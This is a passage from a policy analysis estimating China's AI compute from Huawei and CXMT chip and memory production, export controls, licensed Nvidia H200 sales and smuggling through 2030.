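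The Institute for Progress figures appear in *AI and the American Dream* (Feith, 2026), testimony to the Senate Banking Committee by a fellow of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank. The Institute for Progress puts US production at 6.89 million B300-equivalents, or about 16 million H100e at the 8-bit rate of 2.3 H100e per B300. Its range for Huawei is about 140,000 to 370,000 H100e at the same rate. Grunewald's forecast for Chinese-made Ascends, about 80,000 B300-equivalents (180,000 H100e), is near the lower end of that range.

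Huawei's target of 750,000 Ascend 950PRs suggests the upper end. At half an H100e each, they come to 375,000 H100e. Tom's Hardware ranks the 950PR between the H100 and the H200, which would more than double that total, but the ranking seems to depend on 4-bit arithmetic, for which neither Nvidia chip has special hardware. Huawei also expected $12 billion in AI chip revenue for 2026. At the prices reported during the year, the 950PRs would bring in only $6 billion to $9 billion, so Huawei was probably counting on sales of other chips or complete systems too. A total of 300,000 to 600,000 H100e for 2026 seems reasonable.

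Other Chinese designers add to this. McGuire calculates that 300,000 chips from Cambricon, one of the larger ones, would equal 12 percent of Huawei's output in the aggressive case for 2025. But these companies compete with Huawei for SMIC's wafers and for memory. While memory is scarce, a forecaster who estimates each company's output separately may count the same memory twice.

### CXMT's slow start in HBM

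In January 2026, TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2026) described CXMT's HBM3 product as still in early testing. In June, *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026) found that the company was still struggling to produce stacks of eight memory dies reliably.

By late summer CXMT was making small amounts of the more advanced HBM3E, according to The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*. TrendForce's follow-up, *Chinese AI Chipmakers Reportedly Hike Prices on HBM Costs* (2026), adds that CXMT plans a large expansion in 2027 and that Cambricon and Alibaba's chip unit are testing the memory.

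Later reports make this look less like a breakthrough. *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) cites a late-October Reuters story reporting that only 20 to 30 percent of CXMT's HBM3E is usable, compared with about 70 percent at SK Hynix, the Korean market leader. CXMT expected to begin limited production within two months, so the summer output was probably samples and trial runs. One source told Reuters that the memory performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3. On November 25, *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume yet.

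In June, Wang and colleagues assumed an overall yield of about 25 percent for CXMT's eight-layer HBM3 and expected lower yields for more advanced types. If CXMT now achieves 20 to 30 percent on HBM3E, it is doing slightly better than they expected.

The 25 percent estimate for overall memory yield combines losses at two stages. About 35 percent of the dies on a memory wafer are usable, and about 70 percent of the stacks survive assembly. Taller stacks fail more often because each added layer can crack, warp or bond badly. If 70 percent of eight-layer stacks survive and each layer carries the same risk, only about 59 percent of twelve-layer stacks will survive. Raising the overall yield from 25 to 70 percent would give CXMT 2.8 times as many stacks from the same wafers. Unlike a better yield on processor dies, a better memory yield would therefore directly increase the number of AI chips that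 can currently be made.

CXMT can also use more wafers for HBM. Wang and colleagues estimate that it used about 5,000 of its 265,000 monthly wafers for HBM at the end of 2025, and they expect it to use 30,000 a month at the end of 2026, 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. If each wafer holds 500 memory dies, the yields above give about 15 eight-layer stacks per wafer. With steady growth through each year, CXMT would then make about 3 million stacks in 2026 (enough for 0.4 million 910Cs), 8 million in 2027 (1.0 million) and 14 million in 2028 (1.8 million).

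The figure for 2026 is almost certainly too high, because CXMT had not begun regular HBM3E production by late October. If the whole schedule slips by a year, CXMT will supply memory for only about 0.4 million such chips in 2027.

CXMT also has a financial reason to go slowly on HBM. Wang and colleagues note that ordinary memory is more profitable than CXMT's HBM during the current world shortage, and that a wafer yields more than three times as much ordinary memory as HBM. CXMT's share prospectus does not mention an HBM project. The forecast by Wang and colleagues assumes that the government will push the company to convert its production lines. This is plausible because state investors hold a large stake and Beijing wants domestic AI chips. But CXMT would have to give up much of its profit, and a forecast based only on its technical ability would leave this out.

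### Huawei's own memory

Huawei says it has developed two types of HBM, one for the 950PR and a faster one for the 950DT, which is better suited to training and was scheduled for late 2026. Huawei has not disclosed who makes the memory, but Tom's Hardware names CXMT as its partner. Downing reports that Huawei is shipping the memory without a named source.

Forecasts for 2027 and later depend heavily on where this memory comes from. If a Chinese factory makes it, China has a supply that can grow and that estimates of CXMT's output may miss. If Huawei is repackaging memory that it stockpiled or smuggled in, output could fall when the stock runs out or enforcement improves. Wang and colleagues describe one smuggling method in which intermediaries ship partly assembled modules to China, where buyers remove the HBM and put it on Chinese chips.

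Prices suggest that smuggled memory is not plentiful. TrendForce cites Reuters reports that gray-market HBM costs Chinese buyers several times the normal price. The price of Huawei's 950PR rose from about 60,000 yuan at the start of 2026 to more than 80,000 in September, and that of the older 910C rose from about 90,000 to more than 110,000. Huawei's indicated price for the 950DT rose by 20 to 50 percent in two months. Worldwide memory prices account for some of these increases, so they are not an exact measure of the Chinese shortage. But Chinese companies are clearly ready to buy more chips than Huawei can deliver, so for now supply limits its output more than demand does. That is also relevant to whether licensed American chips would displace Chinese ones.

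### An earlier Ascend 960DT

Huawei's next chip will also come sooner than planned. According to McGuire, Huawei's 2025 plan was to release the Ascend 960 in the last quarter of 2027. Dunya News' *China's Huawei to launch two new AI chips in 2027* (2026) reports that the 960DT is now due in the first quarter of that year and the 960PR in the third. *Huawei aims to deliver faster AI chips, faster* (Cooter, 2026) describes this as nine months early.

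An earlier launch of the Ascend 960DT may not give China more compute, because the chip uses so much memory. ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026) lists it with 288 gigabytes, compared with 128 for the 910C. McGuire expected the 960 to be the first Huawei chip to outperform an H200. If it only just does so, it counts as about 1 H100e and needs 288 gigabytes per H100e, compared with 168 for the 910C. With a fixed supply of memory, switching from the 910C to the 960DT would then reduce output, measured in H100e, by about 40 percent.

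The chips would still be useful because the 960DT's memory is three times as fast as the 910C's, a difference that H100e does not capture. Huawei may therefore improve its AI services even if a projection in H100e shows little gain. A launch date also does not show how many chips will ship. The bank JP Morgan estimates that SMIC needs about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a finished Ascend, while TSMC needs about three for similar chips, according to Tom's Hardware. Most 960DTs made from wafers that SMIC starts in mid-2027 will therefore reach customers in 2028.

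Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030, despite Huawei's plans and the expansion of Chinese memory production.

### A weak and a strong ramp to 2030

Forecasters often describe the growth of Chinese production as a weak or strong "ramp". The table shows one possible version of each for 2030, assuming 500 memory dies per wafer, twelve dies per HBM stack and eight stacks per chip.

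| | Weak ramp | Strong ramp |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers a month for HBM | 100,000 | 200,000 |
| Overall HBM yield | 25% | 60% |
| HBM stacks made in the year | 12.5 million | 60 million |
| Performance per chip | 1 H100e | 2 H100e |
| Output in the year | about 1.6 million H100e | about 15 million H100e |
| Processor die yield | 30% | 60% |
| Processor wafers needed a month | about 14,000 | about 69,000 |
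| Access to tools | Allies block sales and servicing, and Chinese tools are poor substitutes | Imports continue, or stockpiles and Chinese tools replace them |

In the weak ramp, CXMT reaches the HBM capacity that Wang and colleagues expect for 2028 in 2030, and its yield does not improve. In the strong ramp, it devotes twice as many wafers to HBM, and its yield is 2.4 times as high, close to SK Hynix's present yield. The chip it supplies is nearly as powerful as Nvidia's B300 and twice as powerful as the one in the weak ramp. Together, these factors make the difference between the ramps almost tenfold. Neither ramp includes smuggled memory.

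The estimate of processor wafers needed assumes that each die is as fast as one in the 910C. In the weak ramp, SMIC has far more capacity than it needs, and memory remains the limit. In the strong ramp, AI chips would use most of the 80,000 advanced wafers a month that Patel and colleagues forecast for 2027, so SMIC would probably have to expand as well. It plans to expand, and Tom's Hardware reports a goal of half a million wafers a month by 2030. Two plants dedicated to Huawei are also under way.

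Even a strong ramp would leave China well behind the US, because its output of 15 million H100e in 2030 would be about what the Institute for Progress expects American companies to produce in 2026. A strong ramp would still make a large difference to Chinese firms if imports and rentals shrank. In Rhodium Group's strict-enforcement scenario, the US lead in 2030 is 17-fold with a weak ramp and 5-fold with a strong one.

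The evidence from late 2026 is closer to the weak ramp. CXMT has a low HBM yield and almost no volume, and Huawei has not shown that it has a lasting source of memory. This could change within four years. CXMT's overall memory capacity is nearly as large as that of Micron, the third-largest producer, so it already has wafers it could convert to HBM. CXMT's HBM yield is probably the most informative figure to watch in 2027. If it reaches 40 or 50 percent while output grows, the strong ramp becomes much more plausible.

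### What equipment controls can limit

US and allied governments restrict the machines that Chinese factories use to make dies and memory. The most important are lithography machines, which project circuit patterns onto a wafer with light. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the most advanced type, which uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and China can't buy it. Chinese factories rely on ASML's deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, including an immersion type that prints finer patterns by putting water between the lens and the wafer. To make 7-nanometer chips with these, SMIC has to print some layers in several passes, which takes longer and creates more chances for defects.

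The restrictions have gaps. Patel and colleagues point out that ASML could still sell China the NXT:1980, an immersion machine that can make 7-nanometer chips. According to Feith, American toolmakers also ship to China from factories in other countries, and Dutch and Japanese companies sell China tools, parts and servicing that the US restricts at home.

The proposed MATCH Act is meant to close these gaps. According to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China's Access* (2026), it would cover immersion DUV machines and support for those already in China, and would give allies 150 days to adopt matching controls. If they did not, Feith says, Washington could use its authority over foreign products that contain American technology. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts ASML's potential lost sales at up to $9 billion.

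*Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Dutch government told Politico the bill's reach over ASML's sales was unacceptable between partners. According to *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash* (2026), from the Chinese state outlet People's Daily Online, the Dutch prime minister called the bill "extremely unwise" in early December, and the EU's trade commissioner has also objected. SemiAnalysis still expects more legislation, and on December 4 *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) listed the bill among the measures on the way. The bill's supporters will probably have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

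If the act passes, its effect on AI chips will depend on which machines China loses. In the weak ramp, SMIC could lose most of its advanced capacity before processor dies became scarce. Controls that stopped CXMT from converting wafers to HBM would reduce AI chip output right away, in proportion to the memory lost. Both companies need immersion machines, but HBM also requires tools that drill tiny vertical connections through each memory die and bond the dies together. Patel and colleagues think well-designed controls on these tools could slow CXMT greatly, but they warn that it can buy drilling tools from Japan, run older bonding machines more slowly, or send the work to other Chinese companies. Blacklisting CXMT alone would therefore leave much of the supply chain unaffected.

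### Why controls take years to work

Equipment controls limit the capacity factories can add later, but machines already in place keep running. If Congress passed the MATCH Act in July 2027, the 150 days it gives allies would end in December, and ASML could deliver machines until then. If a factory then needed a year to bring a machine into full use and eight more months to turn the first wafers into AI chips, the last machines would add to output from about August 2029, so the act would have little effect on new capacity before the second half of that year.

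Stockpiled tools make the delay longer. Patel and colleagues report that CXMT bought years' worth of tools in 2024 because it expected the US to blacklist it, though the US then did not. They also note that allies often adopt new US controls six months later or not at all, which gives Chinese companies time to place rush orders. If SMIC or CXMT has another year's worth of tools in storage, the effect on new capacity moves from 2029 to 2030, the last year of most projections.

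A ban on servicing could work sooner, reducing output from existing lines within months unless Chinese companies have stockpiled parts or trained their own technicians. Lithography machines need spare parts, software and regular adjustment, and without ASML's engineers they would probably break down more often and produce more defects.

A short delay before export controls take effect can allow large shipments to China, as happened with the 2024 memory controls. The US announced them on December 2 and required full compliance on December 31. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung shipped 7 million HBM stacks to China in between. That is enough for 875,000 910Cs, or about 665,000 H100e, more than Huawei's target for the 950PR in 2026. The MATCH Act's 150-day delay would allow a similar rush to buy chipmaking machines unless allied governments stopped it.

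How long stockpiled memory lasts depends on how fast the chipmaker uses it and how much new memory it can get:

years until the stock runs out = stock ÷ (yearly use − yearly new supply)

A chipmaker that has 8 million memory stacks in storage, uses 6 million a year and receives 2 million new ones a year can maintain its output for two years. Output then falls by two-thirds, unless Chinese factories can make 6 million stacks a year by that time. An export control can therefore appear to fail for two years and then have a large effect.

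Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and others argue that tighter controls would speed up China's move to self-sufficiency, as Rhodium Group describes. This is partly right, because Chinese toolmakers can win customers more easily when ASML can't serve them. SiCarrier, a tool company set up by Huawei, recently raised $2.8 billion. Feith replies that Beijing wanted self-sufficiency long before the controls, and that China came to dominate industries such as solar panels and batteries without comparable restrictions. Feith's view is more convincing for the years to 2030. Chinese factories have money and strong government support, but the machines are difficult to copy, and a new Chinese tool has to work reliably in a factory before it adds any chips. Huang may prove right over a longer period, particularly if the US tightens controls but allies keep selling China enough machines and parts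 to learn from.

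## Legal sales of H20, H200 and stronger chips

Licensed American chips could add more to China's compute in a year than Chinese factories do, but few arrived in 2026. US rules allowed sales of up to about a million H200s, and Chinese companies ordered more than 2 million. By early December, probably fewer than 100,000 had reached mainland China.

### How the January 2026 rule works

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security rule, officials review an application case by case only if the chip's memory bandwidth is under 6.5 terabytes a second and its total processing performance (TPP) is under 21,000. TPP is the chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number, at whichever precision gives the highest result. An H200 has a TPP of about 15,800 (1,979 × 8). A B300 has a TPP of about 60,000, because it performs some 15,000 trillion operations a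 second on 4-bit numbers. The B30A, a halved B300 that Nvidia proposed for China, would have a TPP of about 30,000, so officials would still presume denial.

The chip must also have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out, and the applicant has to certify that:

- total exports of the product to China will not exceed 50 percent of what US customers have received;
- the sale will not delay any US order or take factory capacity from similar or better chips for US users;
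- the buyer is not a military or intelligence user and will keep such users from reaching the chips remotely;
- the buyer has security and customer-screening procedures, and has named any remote customers in China and several other countries;
- an independent American laboratory will test samples from every shipment in the United States.

The new policy covers only exports from the United States. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the chips are shipped to the United States for testing before they go to China. The US government charges a 25 percent tariff when they enter, which is how it collects the 25 percent fee that, as JD Supra notes, President Trump attached to the sales in December 2025. A presumption of denial still applies to shipments directly from Taiwan and to sales to Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries.

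*Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), argues that nobody can enforce the conditions on users. Once a chip is in China, its owner can move it or let others use it without the exporter's knowledge, and the Chinese military already seeks tools built on commercial AI models. This is a serious objection to the rule, but it does not affect a compute projection, which counts chips regardless of who uses them. The important conditions for a projection are the 50 percent cap and the protection of US supply.

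### Where the ceiling of about a million comes from

The number of chips the cap allows is:

ceiling = chips sold worldwide × share installed in the US × 50%

*When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer*, published by the Institute for Progress (IFP) in March 2026, starts from Epoch AI's estimate that Nvidia had sold 4.3 million H100s and H200s by the end of 2025. IFP assumes that about half were H200s and that 75 percent of those went to the United States, which gives a ceiling of about 790,000 H200s for China. A similar AMD chip, the MI325X, adds 30,000. IFP then allows for sales that Epoch AI may have missed and puts the upper limit at one million. IAPS gets 890,000 by assuming somewhat higher US sales of nearly 1.8 million chips.

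Nvidia does not publish H200 sales separately, so the assumption that H200s make up half of the total is the weakest part of the calculation. The ceiling would be about 645,000 if H200s were 40 percent of the 4.3 million, and about 970,000 if they were 60 percent.

Phillips-Robins and Tan (2026) write in *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* that the rule could allow as many as 2 million sales. Because the rule caps a chip's sales to China at half its US sales, reaching that number with the H200 alone would require 4 million US sales, nearly as many as Nvidia's worldwide sales of H100s and H200s combined. The rule also covers weaker chips, so the H100 would have its own allowance of roughly 800,000. But IFP expects licenses only for the H200 and the MI325X, because the accompanying tariff order names just those two. The H20 gets no allowance under the rule because it has no US sales. Its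 licenses fall under a separate requirement that the US imposed in 2025.

The cap counts every shipment since a product's launch, so it is a single allowance for the whole period rather than a yearly quota. It will hardly grow, because American buyers have moved on to newer chips. Recorded sales of the H100 and H200 fell from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025. At that rate, the cap would rise by at most 35,000 chips a year. Adding 890,000 H200s to a forecast every year until 2030 would therefore misapply the rule.

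Extending the same cap to newer chips would have a much larger effect. In its December 2025 study of Hopper sales, the Institute for Progress estimated that customers worldwide would have installed 3.1 million Blackwell chips by the end of that year. If 75 percent were in the United States, a 50 percent cap would have let China buy about 1.2 million, or 2.7 million H100e. The allowance would have grown each quarter as US customers bought more.

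### What 890,000 chips would add

The same number of H20s and H200s would differ greatly in arithmetic speed but much less in memory bandwidth.

| Measure | 890,000 H200s | 890,000 H20s |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit arithmetic (H100e) | 0.89 million | 0.13 million |
| Memory bandwidth (number of H100s with the same total) | 1.28 million | 1.06 million |

The H20s would provide 15 percent of the H200s' arithmetic but 83 percent of their memory bandwidth. A policy that allows the H20 and bans the H200 therefore restricts training far more than it restricts serving users. Serving users can take relatively few chips. IAPS estimates that 100,000 H200s could in theory let DeepSeek serve more than 800 million users a month.

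If China owned 1.8 million H100e at the end of 2025, as ChinaTalk's count suggests, an extra 0.89 million would increase its stock by about half. IAPS says that sales at the cap would raise China's "total processing power" by over 250 percent, but that requires a baseline of about 0.36 million H100e or less, which is roughly one year of Chinese chip production. IFP also uses a single year's output when it claims that a million chips would be about four times what China could make in 2026. Both comparisons are reasonable, but neither measures the change in China's total stock.

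### Scenarios with much larger sales

IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (October 2025) compares the compute that the US and China would gain from chips made in 2026. IFP expected 6.89 million B300-equivalents from American companies. Without exports to China, US users would get 75 percent of these, or 5.17 million, and users in partner countries would get the rest. China would make 167,000 B300-equivalents, so the US would gain 31 times as much compute as China.

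The other scenarios add American chips to China's side. The table gives the results for two assumptions about supply.

| Scenario | American chips China obtains, as a share of planned output | US advantage if factories make extra chips for China | US advantage if output is fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exports, no smuggling | 0% | 31x | 31x |
| Smuggling only | 4% | 11.7x | 11.2x |
| Conservative B30A sales | 16% | 4.0x | 3.3x |
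| Baseline B30A sales | 28% | 2.4x | 1.7x |
| Aggressive sales of all brands | 45% | 1.6x | China leads by 1.1x |

Most of the range comes from assumptions about Chinese demand. In the conservative case, China buys 26 percent of Nvidia's planned output, matching its share of Nvidia's revenue before the 2022 controls. In the baseline case, it buys 45 percent, based on Chinese companies' stockpiling of chipmaking tools in 2024. The aggressive case applies the 45 percent to every American designer, including Google and Amazon. Because those two mostly rent out their chips rather than sell them, a Chinese lead is very unlikely. Fixed output has a smaller effect, which grows with sales because each chip sold to China leaves one fewer for other buyers.

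These ratios cover only the compute added in one year. If China began with 1.8 million H100e and the United States with seven times as much, the United States would still own about twice as much total compute as China after the most aggressive case.

The October study defines B300-equivalents by TPP, so each is worth about 3.8 H100s. At that rate, its estimate of Huawei's 2026 output is about 235,000 to 605,000 H100e. Converting at the 8-bit rate of 2.3 gives 140,000 to 370,000 H100e, which is too low.

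IFP's December study repeated the exercise for the H200, with separate estimates for 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic. With no exports or smuggling, the US advantage was 21x at 8 bits and 49x at 4 bits. About 70 percent of the new US compute could use 4-bit arithmetic, which is roughly three times as fast as 8-bit, so US compute would be 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 = 2.4 times as large. China would gain almost nothing from 4-bit arithmetic, because neither the H200 nor Huawei's chips support it.

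With unlimited H200 sales, the advantage fell to between 1.3x (1.2x in the study's summary) and 4.0x at 8 bits, and to between 2.1x and 6.7x at 4 bits. IFP assumed that Chinese companies would spend as much as they would have on B30As, plus up to $15 billion in subsidies. This money would buy less compute, because a training cluster of H200s provides about 70 percent as much 8-bit compute per dollar as one of B300s. IFP considered the 8-bit results closer to current practice because, in late 2025, it knew of no company that used the extra 4-bit speed in training.

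The January rule caps sales, so scenarios with unlimited sales are a poor guide to China's compute stock. Under IFP's assumptions, China would make about 0.63 million H100e in 2026, and the United States would gain 13.3 million, or 21 times as much. Adding 890,000 H200s to China's total would reduce the US advantage to about 9x at 8 bits, or about 20x if American companies use 4-bit arithmetic.

McGuire considered sales to China of three million H200s in 2026 and 4.5 million in 2027. The 2026 sales alone would give China more compute than it could make in any year before 2028 or 2029. They would use about 9 percent of the computing power Nvidia produces that year, so Nvidia could plausibly have supplied them. But McGuire wrote before the cap existed, and three million is more than three times the cap and well above the roughly two million H200s that Chinese companies ordered.

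### What had reached China by December 2026

No licensed H20s seem to have reached China since the US reopened sales in July 2025. Brookings reports that Nvidia sold none and stopped making the chip. The roughly 1.5 million H20s in China arrived before sales reopened. Trump declined to allow sales of the B30A. The published figures for the H200 do not all measure the same thing.

| Stage | H200s |
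|---|---|
| Chinese orders by January 2026 | More than 2 million |
| Allowed by the 50 percent cap | About 0.8 to 1.0 million |
| US licenses | About 10 companies, with up to 100,000 chips each |
| In storage in Hong Kong in early November | About 600,000 |
| Nvidia's licensed sales in the quarter to October 25 | $2.4 billion, or at most about 89,000 chips at $27,000 each |
| Known deliveries to the mainland | About 10,000 each for several companies |

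H200 deliveries to China began late. In mid-July, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" so far (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). His statement covered Hong Kong as well as the mainland (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026). Washington was meanwhile licensing more buyers (Li, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, 2026). The first substantial deliveries came in August, when ByteDance and Tencent received about 10,000 chips each (Tom's Hardware, *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*).

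If all ten licensed companies had received 10,000 chips each, the total would be 100,000. Nvidia's revenue of $2.4 billion implies at most 89,000, and fewer if it includes servers or networking equipment. A reasonable estimate for the mainland is 40,000 to 90,000 chips, or 5 to 10 percent of the cap.

Most of the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong are probably still unsold. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) attributes the 600,000 figure to two people familiar with the matter. At $27,000 each, the chips would be worth about $16 billion, nearly seven times Nvidia's reported sales. A large unsold stock also fits Tom's Hardware's August report that Nvidia held around 500,000 H200s that it had built largely for Chinese customers.

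Few of them could run in Hong Kong, which lacks the power. An eight-chip H200 server draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, so 600,000 chips would need about 765 megawatts, not counting cooling. Since a compute stock consists of working chips, a projection should leave these out of the 2026 total and treat them as a possible addition in 2027.

Deliveries were far below the cap mainly because China's National Development and Reform Commission has to approve each purchase and has mostly withheld approval. Demand, supply and US licensing do not explain the shortfall. Chinese companies had ordered twice what the cap allows, Nvidia had 700,000 H200s in stock in late 2025 and made another 250,000 by early March, and Washington had licensed about a million.

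Nvidia's own halt on AI chip shipments to China has been a second obstacle since November 17, when Colette Kress, then its acting chief executive, announced it. AsiaOne reports that she didn't say whether the halt was permanent. Nvidia also left these sales out of its forecast for the next quarter (Betz, 2026, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*). The halt came days after Jensen Huang resigned and one day after Washington announced new export rules, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Huang is back as chief executive, but a consultant quoted by Kok, Yew and Ng (2026), in *Jensen Huang is back, but China’s AI chip crunch*, expects Nvidia to be stricter about compliance.

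Forecasters misjudged Beijing's policy more than market demand. Grunewald's central forecast implied about 440,000 H200s in 2026, at least five times as many as seem to have reached the mainland. McGuire called China's refusal of American chips "almost certainly a negotiating tactic", and IFP expected such restrictions to be short-lived or to shrink. These views were reasonable because Chinese companies badly needed the chips, but Beijing kept most of them out even after Washington offered a much better chip than the H20. Forecasts for 2027 and later should therefore estimate separately how many chips Washington will allow and what share of them Beijing will admit.

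### Do American chips replace Chinese ones?

Supporters argue that sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology and take customers from Huawei. Kessler said that selling the H200 would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. Huang has called conceding the Chinese market a disservice to the United States. IFP and McGuire reply that Chinese chipmakers can already sell everything they make, so imports add to China's total compute.

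The two sides disagree about how much Chinese production each import prevents:

net gain for China = imported compute − Chinese-made compute that the imports prevent

In the short run, imports probably displace almost no Chinese chip production. Kok and colleagues cite an analyst's report that SMIC is running at 98 percent of capacity and that buyers such as DeepSeek wait more than a year for the newest Chinese chips. Huawei could therefore lose many orders and still sell all the chips it makes. Beijing's approval process reduces the effect further, because officials can limit imports to orders that Chinese companies can't fill.

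Nvidia's argument is stronger over a longer period. Weaker demand from Huawei would give CXMT another reason not to convert its production lines to HBM. Engineers who can use Nvidia's software also have less reason to improve Huawei's. Paul Triolo, an analyst quoted by Brookings, thinks large H200 purchases could slow the adoption of Chinese chips for these reasons. Beijing seems to worry about this, since it is holding back chips that Chinese companies want.

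If China bought 890,000 H200s, Chinese chipmakers would have to produce 0.89 million H100e less by the end of 2030 for China to have no more compute than it would have had without them. In a strong ramp, with output of about 15 million H100e in 2030, a 6 percent cut in that year alone would be enough, while in a weak ramp, with output of 1.6 million, the cut would have to be 56 percent. Nvidia's argument is therefore most plausible if Chinese chipmaking is about to grow very quickly, which the evidence on memory does not yet suggest.

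H200 sales seem unlikely to cause even a 6 percent cut. Beijing can reserve customers for Chinese chips, and according to IFP it has already pushed DeepSeek to use Huawei's chips, which led to a failed training run. DeepSeek has since adapted its V4 model to Huawei's chips. Brookings blames the export controls, particularly Washington's reversals on the H20, for this drive toward self-reliance. That may be right, but new sales would not reverse the drive. The critics have the stronger case for the years to 2030, so a projection should count nearly all of any H200 imports as additional compute.

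Many of those making these arguments have a stake in the outcome. Nvidia earned 20 to 25 percent of its revenue in China before the controls. The US government also earns money from the sales, about $600 million if it collected 25 percent of the $2.4 billion. Huawei benefits when Beijing keeps Nvidia out. IFP and McGuire favor strict controls, and their scenarios with very large sales make loosening them look dangerous. Brookings, which opposes extending the controls to more countries, discloses that it receives donations from Google, which designs AI chips and sells cloud services worldwide.

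### When sales to China reduce US supply

The effect of a sale on US supply depends on when Nvidia made the chip. Selling chips already in a warehouse reduces US supply only if an American customer would have bought them at the price China pays. IFP finds the public evidence of such demand weak. Sales of new H200s had collapsed by late 2025, although the price of renting one in the cloud rose from about $3.20 to $4.00 an hour that year. Chinese buyers were paying about $27,000 per chip, compared with $30,000 to $34,000 on the open US market. Some large American customers reportedly paid as little as $17,000, so it is unclear which country's buyers were paying less.

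New H200 production, by contrast, competes with better chips for scarce parts. An H200 uses six stacks of the same memory as Nvidia's B200, which uses eight. If the supply of that memory is fixed, each extra H200 means 0.75 (6 ÷ 8) fewer B200s. A B200 performs about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so the world loses 3,375 trillion (0.75 × 4,500) for the 1,979 trillion each H200 provides. IFP concludes that the United States loses 1.7 times as much compute as China gains. That is an upper limit, since memory makers might find some extra capacity. American users would also get only about 75 percent of the missing B200s, which reduces the US loss to about 1.3 times China's gain.

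The three big HBM makers had sold all their 2026 output, and TSMC's customers wanted three times as many 3-nanometer wafers as it could make. In early March, Nvidia paused H200 production while it waited for Beijing, and it reportedly moved the capacity to its next generation of chips for American customers. By IFP's method, the 250,000 H200s it had just made used capacity that could have produced up to 187,500 B200s, or about 430,000 H100e. If those H200s are now in storage in Hong Kong, making them reduced the compute available to American buyers while adding almost none to China's stock.

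The shortage could also lower the ceiling, because the January rule forbids diverting factory capacity from US users. Strict officials would refuse a license for any H200 made during the shortage. Only the 700,000 chips that Nvidia had in stock in late 2025 would then qualify, fewer than the 50 percent cap allows. The rule does not specify a test for diversion, and officials could easily be more lenient.

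Congress has tried to give American buyers firmer protection. The GAIN AI Act, which failed in late 2025, included a fair-pricing requirement meant to stop sellers from offering China a better price. IFP considers the pending AI OVERWATCH Act part of the same effort to put American customers first. That act would also let Congress review and block individual sales of advanced chips, as it can with arms exports. Because an administration can rewrite the January rule at any time, such a law would make legal imports easier to forecast beyond 2028.

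### Limiting China's total compute

Phillips-Robins and Tan, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, would replace the present approach with a limit on the ratio of US to Chinese compute. They estimate that the ratio is now between 9 and 12 to 1 and suggest keeping it around 8 or 9 to 1. They would also restrict exports to chips no better than those China makes in quantity. The H200 would not qualify because it has about a third more processing power than Huawei's 910C. Republican Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, wants a stricter minimum of 10 to 1 and would stop sales whenever the ratio falls below it.

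Limits on chip quality let a country make up for weaker chips by buying more of them. A minimum ratio of US to Chinese compute addresses this weakness, but applying it requires knowing how much compute China has. Suppose the United States has 18 million H100e and China has 1.8 million. A minimum of 8 to 1 would let China reach 2.25 million, so Washington could license another 450,000 H100e. If China already had 2.25 million, which is well within the uncertainty about smuggling and domestic output, Washington should license none. Moolenaar proposes a yearly estimate by US intelligence agencies, and Phillips-Robins and Tan note that an error in it would distort a whole year of sales.

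A fixed ratio would also let China's compute grow as fast as America's. If the US stock doubled to 36 million H100e, China's limit at 8 to 1 would double to 4.5 million, and Washington could license sales of whatever part of that China had not obtained by other means. The policy would preserve the US lead but would not cap China's compute at a fixed amount.

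## Smuggling under weak and strong enforcement

Smugglers probably brought far more restricted chips into China in 2026 than licensed sellers did. In *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, Grunewald (2026) estimates that about 40,000 licensed H200s had entered the mainland by November. Epoch AI's central estimate for smuggling in 2025 was 280,000 chips, many of them faster than the H200. Nobody keeps a record of smuggled chips, so estimates extrapolate from partial evidence from prosecutors, journalists and customs statistics.

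### From known cases to a total

Epoch AI's April 2026 study made two estimates of the chips physically moved into China by the end of 2025. One starts from chips that went missing from legitimate supply chains, and the other from chips on sale in China.

For the missing chips, Epoch AI collected twelve cases from indictments and press investigations. Two of them account for almost 90 percent of the compute. The larger is the Supermicro case, in which US prosecutors valued the diverted Nvidia chips at $2.5 billion. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents Nvidia chips to Chinese firms. Some of these chips may never have reached China, so Epoch AI counts 50 to 100 percent of the Supermicro chips and 0 to 100 percent of the missing Megaspeed chips. The last column of the table uses the middle of each range.

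| Alleged case | Chips | H100e | H100e at the middle of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | 80,000 | 141,000 | 106,000 |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | 111,000 | 56,000 |
| Ten smaller cases | 27,000 | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| Total | 157,000 | 282,000 | 192,000 |

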